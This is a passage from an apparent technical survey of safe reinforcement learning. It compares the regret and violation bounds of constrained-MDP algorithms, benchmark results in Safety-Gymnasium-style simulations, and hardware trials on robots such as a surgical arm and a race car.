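Wei and colleagues prove that Triple-Q's total violation is zero or less if the number of episodes, K, is large enough. This total lets episodes under the limit offset those over it. The proof requires ε to be at most half of m, the margin by which some policy can stay within the limit. Since ε shrinks only as K^(−0.2), K must be very large. For the three-state problem, with m at 1, the formula requires about 10⁵¹ episodes. Without its constants and logarithms, which the figures for DOPE and OptPess-LP also leave out, it would still require about 4 × 10¹³. A shorter run may well stay within the limit, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

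### What the rates mean

The table omits constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. N is the number of transitions with non-zero probability. Every method except OptCMDP assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, even if the user doesn't know it.

| Algorithm | Uses a model | Known in advance | Regret | Violation | Violations may cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Yes | No safe policy | √(SNH⁴K) | √(SNH⁴K) | No |
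| OptDual-CMDP (Lagrangian) | Yes | No safe policy | Order √K | Order √K | Yes |
| OptPess-LP | Yes | A strictly safe policy | (H³/m)√(S³AK) | 0 | No |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Yes | The cost of a strictly safe policy | (H³/m)√(S³AK) | Below a constant | Yes |
| DOPE | Yes | A strictly safe policy and its cost | (H³/m)S√(AK) | 0 | No |
| Triple-Q | No | No safe policy | (H⁴/m)√(SA)K^(4/5) | 0 for very large K | Yes |

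The exponents of S are less certain than those of K because papers report them differently. For example, Liu and colleagues convert OptCMDP's bound to H²√(S³AK), while Bura and colleagues give it as H²S√(AK).

At K = 10,000 episodes, √K is 100 and K^(4/5) is about 1,585. To cut the average regret per episode to a tenth, a method with √K regret needs 100 times as many episodes, while one with K^(4/5) regret needs 100,000 times as many.

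Triple-Q's bound grows only as √S and DOPE's grows as S, so Triple-Q's can be smaller when there are many states. With the same margin, 10 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, this happens above about 25,000 states. DOPE's expression is then over 100 million, while an agent that earned nothing would have a regret of at most 100,000. Both bounds are useless at that point, so the comparison doesn't favour either algorithm.

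### Narrowing the gap

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model-free method could improve on the K^(4/5) rate. They described Triple-Q as the first to achieve sublinear regret and zero violation without a simulator, although *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) had already proved sublinear bounds on both regret and violation.

Later progress came partly from work on linear CMDPs, in which known features describe each state and action, and the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in those features. A finite table is a special case with one feature for each state-action pair. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two algorithms for linear CMDPs, from 2022 and 2024, that become model-free when applied to a table. The 2024 algorithm has sublinear bounds on regret and on violation without cancellation.

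*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (October 2026) proved bounds of order √K for both regret and violations, again without cancellation. If this algorithm is also model-free in the tabular setting, model-based and model-free methods have the same rate in K. Model-based methods would still have the stronger safety result, since DOPE combines √K regret with no violations.

That result depends at least as much on the safe starting policy as on the model, and Liu and colleagues suggest extending their combination of optimism and pessimism to model-free algorithms. For a related problem in which rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that keeping violation below order √T forces regret of at least order √T/m, where m is the safety margin. The higher regret that comes with a small margin is therefore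 probably unavoidable here too.

The gap is wider for tasks that run indefinitely, where researchers measure average reward over T steps. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024), model-based methods achieve regret of order √T with zero violation, while model-free methods achieve T^(5/6). For a million steps, these terms equal 1,000 and 100,000. However, *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that model-free methods reach √T when there are no constraints, so the lack of a model can't explain the gap by itself.

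Access to a simulator may remove the difference in data requirements between model-based and model-free methods. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) considers an algorithm that can query any state and action. Its framework can use model-free solvers, and with one choice of solver it matches the near-optimal model-based requirement of about SAH³/ε² samples for an accuracy of ε. But the agent no longer has to reach dangerous states to learn about them, so the bound is little guide to violations on a real machine. Wei and colleagues observe that a perfect simulator is often as hard to build as a model.

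### Neural networks and continuous states

The bounds for finite tables depend on visit counts, which are of little use in a continuous state space because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Dividing the space into a grid doesn't help much. With 100 points per variable, the cart and pole have 10⁸ states, and DOPE's regret bound stays above the largest possible regret until the number of episodes exceeds the square of the number of states, or 10¹⁶.

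Linear features avoid the dependence on S, but someone has to choose them in advance, and the true dynamics have to fit them. A neural network learns its own features, which change during training. Wei and colleagues tested a version of Triple-Q that uses neural networks instead of tables, but their theorem covers only the tabular version.

Some theorems allow a general parameterised policy, including a neural network, but their bounds include an error term. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* gives a policy-gradient method with a regret bound of order T^(4/5) + T√ε_bias, where ε_bias measures how far the class of policies falls short of what the task requires. If ε_bias is 0.01, the second term allows an average loss of 0.1 per step, however much data the method collects.

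State-wise constraints need separate theory. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) presents an algorithm that satisfies its constraint at every step, with regret close to the best rate for unconstrained learning. The paper also proves a lower bound indicating that regret must depend on the problem's safety parameters.

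## Comparisons in simulation

Few theorems cover neural networks on large systems, and their bounds are loose, so the evidence comes mostly from simulated tasks. In one 2025 comparison, a method that plans with a learned world model earned at least as much reward as model-free methods on every task, usually with a far lower final cost. The size of that lead depends on the cost limit, the number of training steps and the choice of tasks. Experiments on model-free methods alone show how much each of these can change a score.

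### The penalty weight and the cost limit

Lagrangian methods are the usual model-free baseline. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured how much the results of these methods depend on the penalty weight. They trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a legged robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. For each task they tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per weight and 35 million steps per run.

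Plotting reward against cost for all these runs shows how strict a given limit is on each task. On the circling task, reward drops steeply when the cost limit is below about 20 and hardly changes above that. On the button task, the trade-off is nearly linear. A limit of 25 is therefore lenient on the circling task but demanding on the button task.

Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed weight from the sweep with the ordinary Lagrangian update and the PID rule. They used limits of 10 and 25 for the point robot and 25 and 400 for the runners, which gives 16 combinations of task and limit:

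| Weight | Mean cost over the limit | Best reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Ordinary update | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| PID rule | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

On the goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, two of them by about half a unit. For the point robot, the ordinary update did best on three of the four tasks at a limit of 10, and the PID rule did best on three of the four at 25. Testing only one limit could therefore have favored either method. The PID rule was tested with only one set of gains and no derivative term, so this is only a partial test of it.

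The limit affects reward even more. On the goal task, the ordinary update earned a reward of 22.8 with a limit of 25 and only 6.6 with a limit of 10. Results also vary widely between runs. With a fixed weight, one running task had a mean cost of 284 with a limit of 400, but the standard deviation across seeds was 428, so some runs must have far exceeded the limit.

### The same algorithm on different tasks

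The OmniSafe results cover 14 tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million steps. CPO met the limit on all six speed-limit tasks but exceeded it on all eight navigation tasks, with mean costs between 29 and 49. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on one speed-limit task and five navigation tasks. The limit is probably easier to meet on speed-limit tasks because a runner's cost depends on its own speed, which its next action affects directly, while a navigating robot has to react to a hazard well before reaching it. CPO's poor results in the original Safety Gym experiments, which all involved navigation, therefore don't apply to every kind of task.

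A score can also look better than the behaviour behind it. In the OmniSafe tables, two methods that train with early termination have a mean cost of exactly 25.00, with no spread, on several navigation tasks, presumably because the episode ends once the agent has used up its budget. A physical robot with the same record would have had 25 unsafe steps before being switched off. On the harder goal task for the point robot, one of the two methods scored 8.6, while the best of the other constrained methods scored 4.6.

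Scores depend even on the implementation. PPO without any safety mechanism scored 113 on the swimming task in OmniSafe, 38 in a second library and 274 in a third. Comparing scores from different papers is risky unless there is evidence that their set-ups match.

### Safety at every step

The experiments described so far limit average cost. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, instead compares model-free methods that aim for a final policy with no unsafe steps. These methods don't try to prevent violations during training, a problem the researchers leave to methods with a known dynamics model or a carefully designed energy function.

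Their condition requires the expected discounted future cost to be at most 0.1 in every state the agent visits. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, an unsafe step that is certain to happen up to 229 steps ahead would break the condition. But it allows a 5% chance of a single unsafe step, so a policy that satisfies it can still sometimes take one.

All the methods use the same learner, TD3, an off-policy algorithm that reuses stored transitions:

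- Safety Layer fits a linear function that predicts the next cost from the action, and makes the smallest change to the action that keeps this prediction within the threshold.
- Recovery RL hands control to a second policy when a cost critic's estimate is too high.
- The Lagrangian method uses one penalty weight, while Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) trains a network to give each state its own.
- Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which Zhang and colleagues propose, trains the policy with a fixed penalty and then adjusts each action in up to 20 small steps that lower the critic's estimate.

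None of these predicts the next state, so all of them are model-free. The tasks range from a cart and pole to simulated driving, and training lasted between 100,000 and 1 million steps, with five seeds. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps in testing at the end of training:

| Task | TD3 alone | Safety Layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 27.17 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
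| Cart and pole | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.40 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 0.17 |
| Point robot reaching goals | 5.41 | 5.17 | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 3.48 | 0.17 |
| Driving | 3.81 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

USL had the lowest rate on five of the six tasks, but it reached zero only on the cart and pole, the smallest system. Even there, about 1,770 of 100,000 training steps (1.77%) were unsafe. On the goal task, USL's low rate came with a reward of 6.4, about half the Lagrangian method's 12.3. USL also took about five times as long as plain TD3 to choose an action, although it could still act 400 times a second.

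Zhang and colleagues designed one of the competing algorithms, so an independent test is useful. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests seven safe algorithms, all built on the same TRPO learner with the same small networks and a target cost of zero. The simulated robots include arms, a drone, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. *GUARD* excludes model-based methods on the grounds that model-free ones "rely less on assumptions".

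Zhao and colleagues conclude that CPO and the Lagrangian methods rarely achieve zero violations, even with a limit of zero. CPO and a variant kept most of the reward but became unsafe on complex robots. The Lagrangian methods were the safest on average but gave up reward. Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about Safety Layer and USL, which correct individual actions. In their overview, these methods reduce cost better than the others, but they come last in averages over four test suites. The choice of robot probably explains the difference, since these methods did well on robot arms and badly on the ant, where the cost is harder to predict.

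USL looked much less impressive here than in the first study. However, Zhao and colleagues describe only its correction step, applied to a policy that TRPO had trained without constraints. In the original study, correction without the penalty left 38.87% of steps unsafe on the speed-limit task, compared with 0.63% for the full method. If GUARD's version omits the penalty, as their description suggests, it isn't a fair test of USL.

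*GUARD* divides each algorithm's cost by that of plain TRPO to get its cost score. Most safe algorithms had lower scores when hazards chased the robot than when they were stationary. But TRPO's own cost rose sharply when the hazards moved, so the safe algorithms may have caused more violations despite their lower scores.

### Learning from imagined experience

To use a world model, an agent records real transitions, trains a network on them to predict the next state, reward and cost, and then trains its policy on the network's predictions. The agent can generate many predicted steps from each real one, so it can practise without taking more steps in the environment. However, the policy may learn to exploit the network's errors, for example by driving through a hazard that the network predicts is slightly to the left of its true position.

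Safe methods differ in how they limit this danger. LAMBDA (As et al., 2022) uses a Bayesian world model, so the policy can account for the model's uncertainty. SafeDreamer (2024) trains a policy on imagined experience and also plans while the agent is running, by searching for action sequences with high predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is below a fixed threshold. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) write in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that SafeDreamer set the standard on Safety Gym-style tasks with camera images as input.

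Latyshev and colleagues propose a method called SPOWL that drops both the images and the fixed threshold. Its world model compresses the state into a short vector and predicts how that vector changes, without ever reconstructing what the robot sees. At each step, the planner proceeds as follows:

1. It generates sequences of three actions, some from the current policy and some at random.
2. It predicts the total reward and cost of each sequence, and adds a critic's estimate of everything after the third action.
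3. It keeps the sequences that are at least as good as the policy's own average on both reward and cost, and samples new ones around them.
4. After several rounds, it compares the first action of the plan with the policy's own choice. The plan wins only if the critics rate it at least as high on reward and no higher on cost.

More than 60% of the actions were planned. On Doggo, the four-legged robot, the policy alone learned faster than the planner alone. Planning helped most when the robot had to push an object.

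Latyshev and colleagues also tested fixed thresholds with the same world model. When the planner counted all future cost, a low threshold stopped learning almost completely, because the untrained policy was so unsafe that nearly every plan exceeded the limit. Higher thresholds let the agent explore, but violations rose quickly. Counting only the next three steps made the agent short-sighted. With a threshold of 1 per three steps, an agent could collect about 70 violations in 200 steps while every plan stayed within the limit.

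### World models against model-free baselines

Every method in the comparison trained for 5 million steps on the same lidar and body-sensor readings. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO, an off-policy model-free algorithm, had a cost limit of 25 per episode, while SPOWL and SafeDreamer aimed for almost none. Each cell gives the final reward and then the final cost:

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CVPO |
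|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 31.0 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
| Point, goals, more clutter | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 3.2 / 26.1 | 2.0 / 22.6 |
| Point, pushing | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 2.4 / 25.5 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| Point, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 1.3 / 22.8 | 10.1 / 53.6 |
| Car, goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 20.2 / 34.8 |
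| Doggo, goals | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Ant, goals | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 0 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

SPOWL had the highest reward on six tasks and nearly tied with CVPO on the seventh, where CVPO's cost was ten times as high. TD-MPC2, the unconstrained method that supplied SPOWL's world model, had a reward of 27.5 and a cost of 52.3 on the first task, so the safety constraint hardly reduced reward there. On the button task, TD-MPC2's reward was 33.4, more than three times SPOWL's.

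Several zeros in the table reflect a failure to learn, since a Doggo that never walks rarely hits anything. Latyshev and colleagues write that the model-free methods learned successfully on Doggo and Ant, but their figures show no reward for any of them on Doggo. SafeDreamer's zero cost on Ant isn't evidence of safety either. SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the task can end sooner, so it couldn't begin to collect data.

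### Steps, limits and tuning

The most obvious objection is that 5 million steps is too few for on-policy methods, which throw data away after each update. The experiments of Spoor and colleagues help here because they ran PPO-Lagrangian for seven times as long on three of the same tasks, and at a stricter limit as well. The cells again give reward and cost:

| Point robot | SPOWL, 5 million steps | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 10, 35 million | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25, 35 million |
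|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.8 / 25.5 |
| Buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 5.6 / 26.7 |
| Pushing | 18.7 / 1.8 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 4.4 / 25.4 |

With more steps, the model-free method nearly matched SPOWL's reward on the goal task when the cost limit was 25. When the limit was 10, it earned far less reward than SPOWL on all three tasks, even though it incurred a higher cost.

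This comparison uses results from two papers, so it depends on their set-ups being similar. Without constraints, TD-MPC2 scored 27.5 on the goal task with a cost of 52 in one set-up, and PPO scored 25.4 with a cost of 56 in the other, the OmniSafe library that Spoor and colleagues used. The two environments therefore seem to score behaviour similarly. Latyshev and colleagues also don't appear to have weakened their baselines. Their PPO-Lagrangian scored 14.5 on this task, against 13.0 in OmniSafe's own results after twice as many steps, and their CPO scored 19.2, against OmniSafe's 20.5.

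SafeDreamer's low rewards are weak evidence against the method as its designers intended it. Its best-known results used images, but this test gave it vectors, and the designers of a rival method ran the test. Latyshev and colleagues also don't state how many seeds they used, which makes the reported spreads hard to interpret.

The different cost limits are a subtler problem. A method with a limit of 25 has no reason to go lower, so its higher final cost is partly a result of the experimental setup. Latyshev and colleagues therefore also ran PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2. It exceeded that limit by a factor of about 4 to 22 on five of the seven tasks and earned almost no reward on the other two. They conclude that the stricter limit worsened both reward and safety. It greatly reduced reward, but it also reduced violations, with a lower final cost than the limit of 25 on four tasks and fewer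 unsafe steps during training on six.

Some of SPOWL's lead may come from reusing data, which off-policy methods such as CVPO do without a dynamics model. CVPO beat both on-policy methods on the pushing and button tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained off-policy methods on a similar goal task for only 500,000 steps, but their reward scores aren't comparable with SPOWL's, since even plain TD3 earned only 13.7 in their version. Because CVPO also reuses data, comparing SPOWL with CVPO shows what prediction itself adds better than comparing it with PPO does. SPOWL earned far more reward than CVPO on six of the seven tasks, and it had the lower final cost on every task that CVPO learned at all.

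### Violations during training and computing time

Final cost excludes unsafe steps taken during training. On the first goal task, an average of 1.33% of SPOWL's training steps were unsafe, or about 66,500 out of 5 million. CPO took about 137,500 unsafe steps and PPO-Lagrangian about 180,500. SPOWL took fewer than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks and fewer than CPO on all but Doggo, where CPO never learned to move towards a goal.

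This advantage is real but smaller than the counts of unsafe steps at the end of training suggest. On four of the seven tasks, SPOWL averaged more than 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 over the whole of training, which was the target set for its competitors. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations occur before a good policy emerges, and name this as the main obstacle to using the method where constraints must hold throughout learning. An agent that learns its world model from scratch has to encounter hazards before it can predict them, much as a model-free agent does.

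Methods trained for the same number of steps can also differ in how much computation they need. SPOWL plans at every step, and Latyshev and colleagues say it needs more computation than purely model-free methods, but they don't compare them at equal computing time. A run of 35 million steps by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 hours on a single processor core. If a policy is only needed in a simulator, where steps are quick to run, the model-free method may be the better choice when the limit is loose. On a physical robot, each step takes real time and each violation may break something, so it is fairer to compare methods at equal steps.

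### A learned model with a learned barrier

SPOWL has no certificate. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add one to a similar design. Their method, PECTS, learns the dynamics with an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts an average next state μ and a covariance Σ that describes the spread around it. Another network learns a barrier function h. The planner accepts an action in state s only if

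$$h(\mu)-L_h\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}\;\ge\;0.95\,h(s)$$

where L_h bounds how sharply h can change, and tr Σ adds up the variances of the state variables. The left side is a cautious estimate of the next margin, so the expected margin may shrink by at most 5% per step.

The planner simulates many action sequences and checks this condition along each one. When a sequence fails, the planner replaces its opening actions with those of a sequence that has passed so far. If every sequence fails in five attempts, the planner ignores the reward and searches for actions that restore the margin.

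The guarantee bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. For the wheeled robot in the experiments, with the stated noise and a start at h = 0.5, the bound is practically zero over 25 steps. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, it rises to about 83%, because the condition then requires less than 1% of the original margin to remain. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the bound is uninformative. The robot may well keep a larger margin than the condition requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

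The theorem also assumes that the learned safe set lies inside the true one, and that the planner's spare margin exceeds the error in the learned model. Training makes both more likely, but an untrained network would satisfy either only by chance.

Kaypak and colleagues report that PECTS outperformed the baselines on two simulated tasks, following a circular path between obstacles and driving to goals. The systems were two wheeled robots and a point mass, with three or four state variables before the goal information is added, far fewer than Doggo or Ant. PECTS also has information that an ordinary constrained agent lacks. A lidar-based sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, including states the robot has never entered, so the robot can learn where a wall is without hitting it. A model-free learner could train a cost critic on the same labels, so a comparison with one that learns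 only from its own collisions would measure the value of the sensor as well as the model.

### Reported violation rates

Kushwaha and Biron report violation rates near zero for methods with a hard safety filter, and between 1% and 10% for methods that shape the reward by adding a penalty or bonus to discourage unsafe behaviour. They warn that the rates can't be compared directly because the underlying papers use different tasks and metrics.

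The warning deserves more weight than the figures. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same Lagrangian method had an unsafe-step rate of 0.03% on the cart and pole and 27.17% on the speed-limit task. Changing only the task therefore changed the rate by more than the supposed gap between filters and reward shaping. Hard filters also tend to appear in papers about small systems with known equations, where low rates are easier to achieve.

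How violations are counted matters just as much. Zhou and colleagues counted runs without a single violation, while Zhang and colleagues counted unsafe steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, one unsafe step makes the run a failure by the first measure and gives a violation rate of 0.001% by the second. Without its margin for model error, Zhou and colleagues' barrier filter looks unsafe by the first measure, even though the cart's violations were tiny.

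A near-zero violation rate therefore depends on the filter, its model and its error margin together. There is good evidence that this combination can prevent nearly all violations on small simulated systems. It is unknown whether it beats a model-free method by as much as the reported rates imply, because testing this would require giving both methods the same task and the same initial knowledge of the system, and counting every unsafe step in training.

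## Trials on physical systems and in language-model training

Researchers can test a safe learning method on a physical machine by deploying a policy trained in a simulator or by letting the agent learn on the machine itself. Deployment tests whether the finished policy still works outside the simulator. Only learning on the machine tests safe exploration, because the agent has to try actions whose real effects it doesn't yet know. Published trials of learning on the machine are encouraging, but they are small, start from a lot of prior knowledge, and don't settle whether model-based or model-free methods are safer.

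### Policies trained in simulation

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* includes an early hardware test of a model-free method. A wheeled Fetch robot had to use lidar to reach a goal outside its field of view. The constraint limited the energy of its collisions, so light contact with a wall was allowed but a hard impact was not. In simulation, the Lyapunov methods had the highest success rates, but they and every other algorithm tested ended training with collision energy above the limit.

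The researchers then ran one of the Lyapunov policies on a real Fetch robot in an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot completed 12 tasks five times each and travelled 500 metres in total. They report that it avoided fixed obstacles and people, and sometimes stayed put when it couldn't find a clear path. It also wobbled, which it hadn't done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. They don't give a collision count or describe running any other algorithm on the robot.

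*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more recent model-free method, which uses PPO. A theorem bounds the method's violations throughout training if the first policy is safe. The researchers trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. These tests provide little evidence about the bound because the implementation didn't meet some of the theorem's assumptions and the robots ran only finished policies.

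Designers can also add a safety filter to a policy after training. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applies a barrier filter to learned policies for a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom and a humanoid with 19. The filter greatly reduced violations without measurably harming normal performance. Under aggressive commands, the filtered robots also kept going longer than robots with only a motor torque limit.

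### What a clean record proves

Suppose that none of the 60 office runs had ended in a collision. The true collision rate could still be well above zero. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. For large n, the answer is close to 3/n:

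| Clean runs | Rough limit, 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 225 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Even a record of no collisions in the office would therefore have been compatible with a true rate of one collision in 20 trips. The real limit would be somewhat higher, because five repetitions of the same task are not fully independent. Most trials of learning on hardware have three to five runs, too few to establish a low failure rate even if no run fails.

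### Learning on a surgical robot

*Recovery RL* (2020) tested safe exploration on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms and rather imprecise cable-driven controls. Using images from an overhead camera, the agent had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

As in the simulated comparisons, a recovery policy takes over from the task policy when a cost critic's estimate is too high. The task policy learns with a model-free algorithm, while the recovery policy can either be model-free or plan with a learned dynamics model.

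The researchers pretrained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations, which they collected by steering the arm towards the nearest obstacle. The agent therefore didn't have to discover what a collision was, but the robot had already had some collisions under supervision. In simulation, skipping this pretraining hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and recovery policy during learning.

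The researchers ran each algorithm three times on the robot. *Recovery RL* clearly beat both an unconstrained learner and a Lagrangian method on the ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio depends on both success and safety, so it can hide large differences in risk. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, the same as an agent with 9 successes and no violations.

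The simulated experiments in the same paper compare the two families more directly, because they change only the recovery policy. The model-free and model-based versions both did well on four navigation tasks, but the model-based version did much better on two tasks where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling others. The researchers suspect that planning with a model compensates for errors in the critic. They also found that most violations occurred when the recovery policy was already active, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot failed to escape it.

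### A race car with a policy to fall back on

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn on a remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It received 60 commands per second, and delays in the controls and the motion-capture cameras made it harder to drive.

The SOOPER algorithm starts with a safe, cautious policy and learns a dynamics model from the car's own data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate is higher where the model is uncertain. If the total is below the budget, the car takes the action; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, SOOPER accepts an action with an estimated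 future cost of 5 and rejects one with an estimate of 7 (ignoring discounting).

The agent does its risky practice inside the learned model. An imagined run ends where the cautious policy would have taken over on the real car, and the agent then receives only the cautious policy's expected reward from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever it can earn more by driving safely itself.

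Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires valid error bounds on the model and a cautious policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. On the car, they replaced the theoretical model with an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed.

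They trained the cautious policy in a simulator based on the car's physics, then repeated the learning on the real car five times. The final policies earned about twice the reward of the cautious one, and the reported cost stayed within the budget throughout. Their main comparisons with other algorithms were in simulation.

### Sampling the ways a machine might behave

A pessimistic estimate can make an agent more cautious than it needs to be. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative, SBSRL, in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Ideally, a policy would be safe under the worst dynamics compatible with the data, but finding those dynamics is intractable. SBSRL instead samples a set of complete dynamics functions from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe under all of them.

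The argument is that, with enough samples, at least one will be very close to the true dynamics. A policy that is safe under every sample is then safe under that one, and so nearly safe on the real machine. A small safety margin κ covers the remaining difference. In episode n, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi,f_m)\le d-\kappa\;\text{ for } m=1,\dots,M,\qquad U_n(\pi)\ge u_n$$

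Here J(π, μₙ) is the policy's expected reward under the model's average prediction, J_C(π, f_m) is its expected cost under the m-th sample, and d is the cost limit. U_n(π) is the expected total model uncertainty along the policy's path. After each episode, the algorithm uses the new data to narrow the model's error bars and moves any part of a sample that lies outside them back to the edge.

SBSRL's last condition drives exploration by requiring only that each episode be informative enough. Many algorithms instead add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states, and the designer has to tune its size. If the policy with the highest reward already meets the condition, the agent follows that policy. Once no safe policy can meet the condition, little remains to be learned within the safe set, so the agent drops it and keeps the best safe policy.

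### Conditions for the guarantee

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and that the user knows a bound B on how far the true dynamics can depart from the initial model, measured with the Gaussian process's kernel as in Berkenkamp's method. They also assume that some policy keeps the expected cost more than κ below the limit under every dynamics function that B allows.

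The number of samples depends on the chance p that a single sample lies within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere:

$$p\ge e^{-D\,(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))},\qquad M\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

D is the number of state variables, and φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function from the process stays within ζ of its average. As with clean runs, being 95% sure of at least one close sample takes about 3/p samples. Suppose B is 1 and φ(ζ) is 5, so a random function stays within ζ of its average about 0.7% of the time. The pendulum, with two state variables, needs about 180,000 samples, and the cart and pole, with four, needs about 11 billion.

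The margin κ makes matters worse because it grows with the square of the episode length T:

$$\kappa=\frac{\zeta\sqrt{D}\,T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where C_max is the highest possible cost per step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. For the pendulum with 100 steps per episode, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.01, keeping κ below 1 requires a ζ of less than one millionth. Samples that close to the truth are extremely rare, so φ(ζ) would be far larger than 5.

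Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can require a large number of samples, but say that far fewer are enough in practice. They used 30 for both simulated systems. The version that follows the theory most closely had no violations in five runs on either system. A faster version, which draws a fresh prediction at every step and isn't covered by the theorem, also had none. When the researchers enforced the limit only on the model's average prediction, the agent broke it on both systems. The experiments support checking several possible models, although the theorem doesn't apply with so few samples.

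A second theorem shows that the algorithm stops after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy. "Optimal" here means the best among policies that the agent can reach from its safe starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. If the best route around an obstacle is safe but every policy between the starting policies and that route would hit the obstacle, the agent may never find the route.

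### Three runs on the car

For the hardware trial, Vignola and colleagues used the race-car set-up of Wendl and colleagues. The car has seven state variables and two controls. Because of the delays, the agent also needed a short history of states and commands, which brought its input to 45 numbers. That was too many for a Gaussian process, so they used five neural networks as the five samples. They state that the theorems don't apply to this version.

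A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 transitions on the real car, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. The agent trained on these before taking over, then learned over 75 episodes in each of three runs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact.

SBSRL earned more reward than the policy it started from, and Vignola and colleagues report that it stayed safe throughout. A version that enforced the limit only on the average of the five cost estimates had higher costs during training. Vignola and colleagues plot the mean cost over the three runs and give no count of violations. The mean can be within the limit even when one run exceeds it. For example, if the three runs had costs of 0, 0 and 40 in an episode, the mean would be 13.3, which is within the limit.

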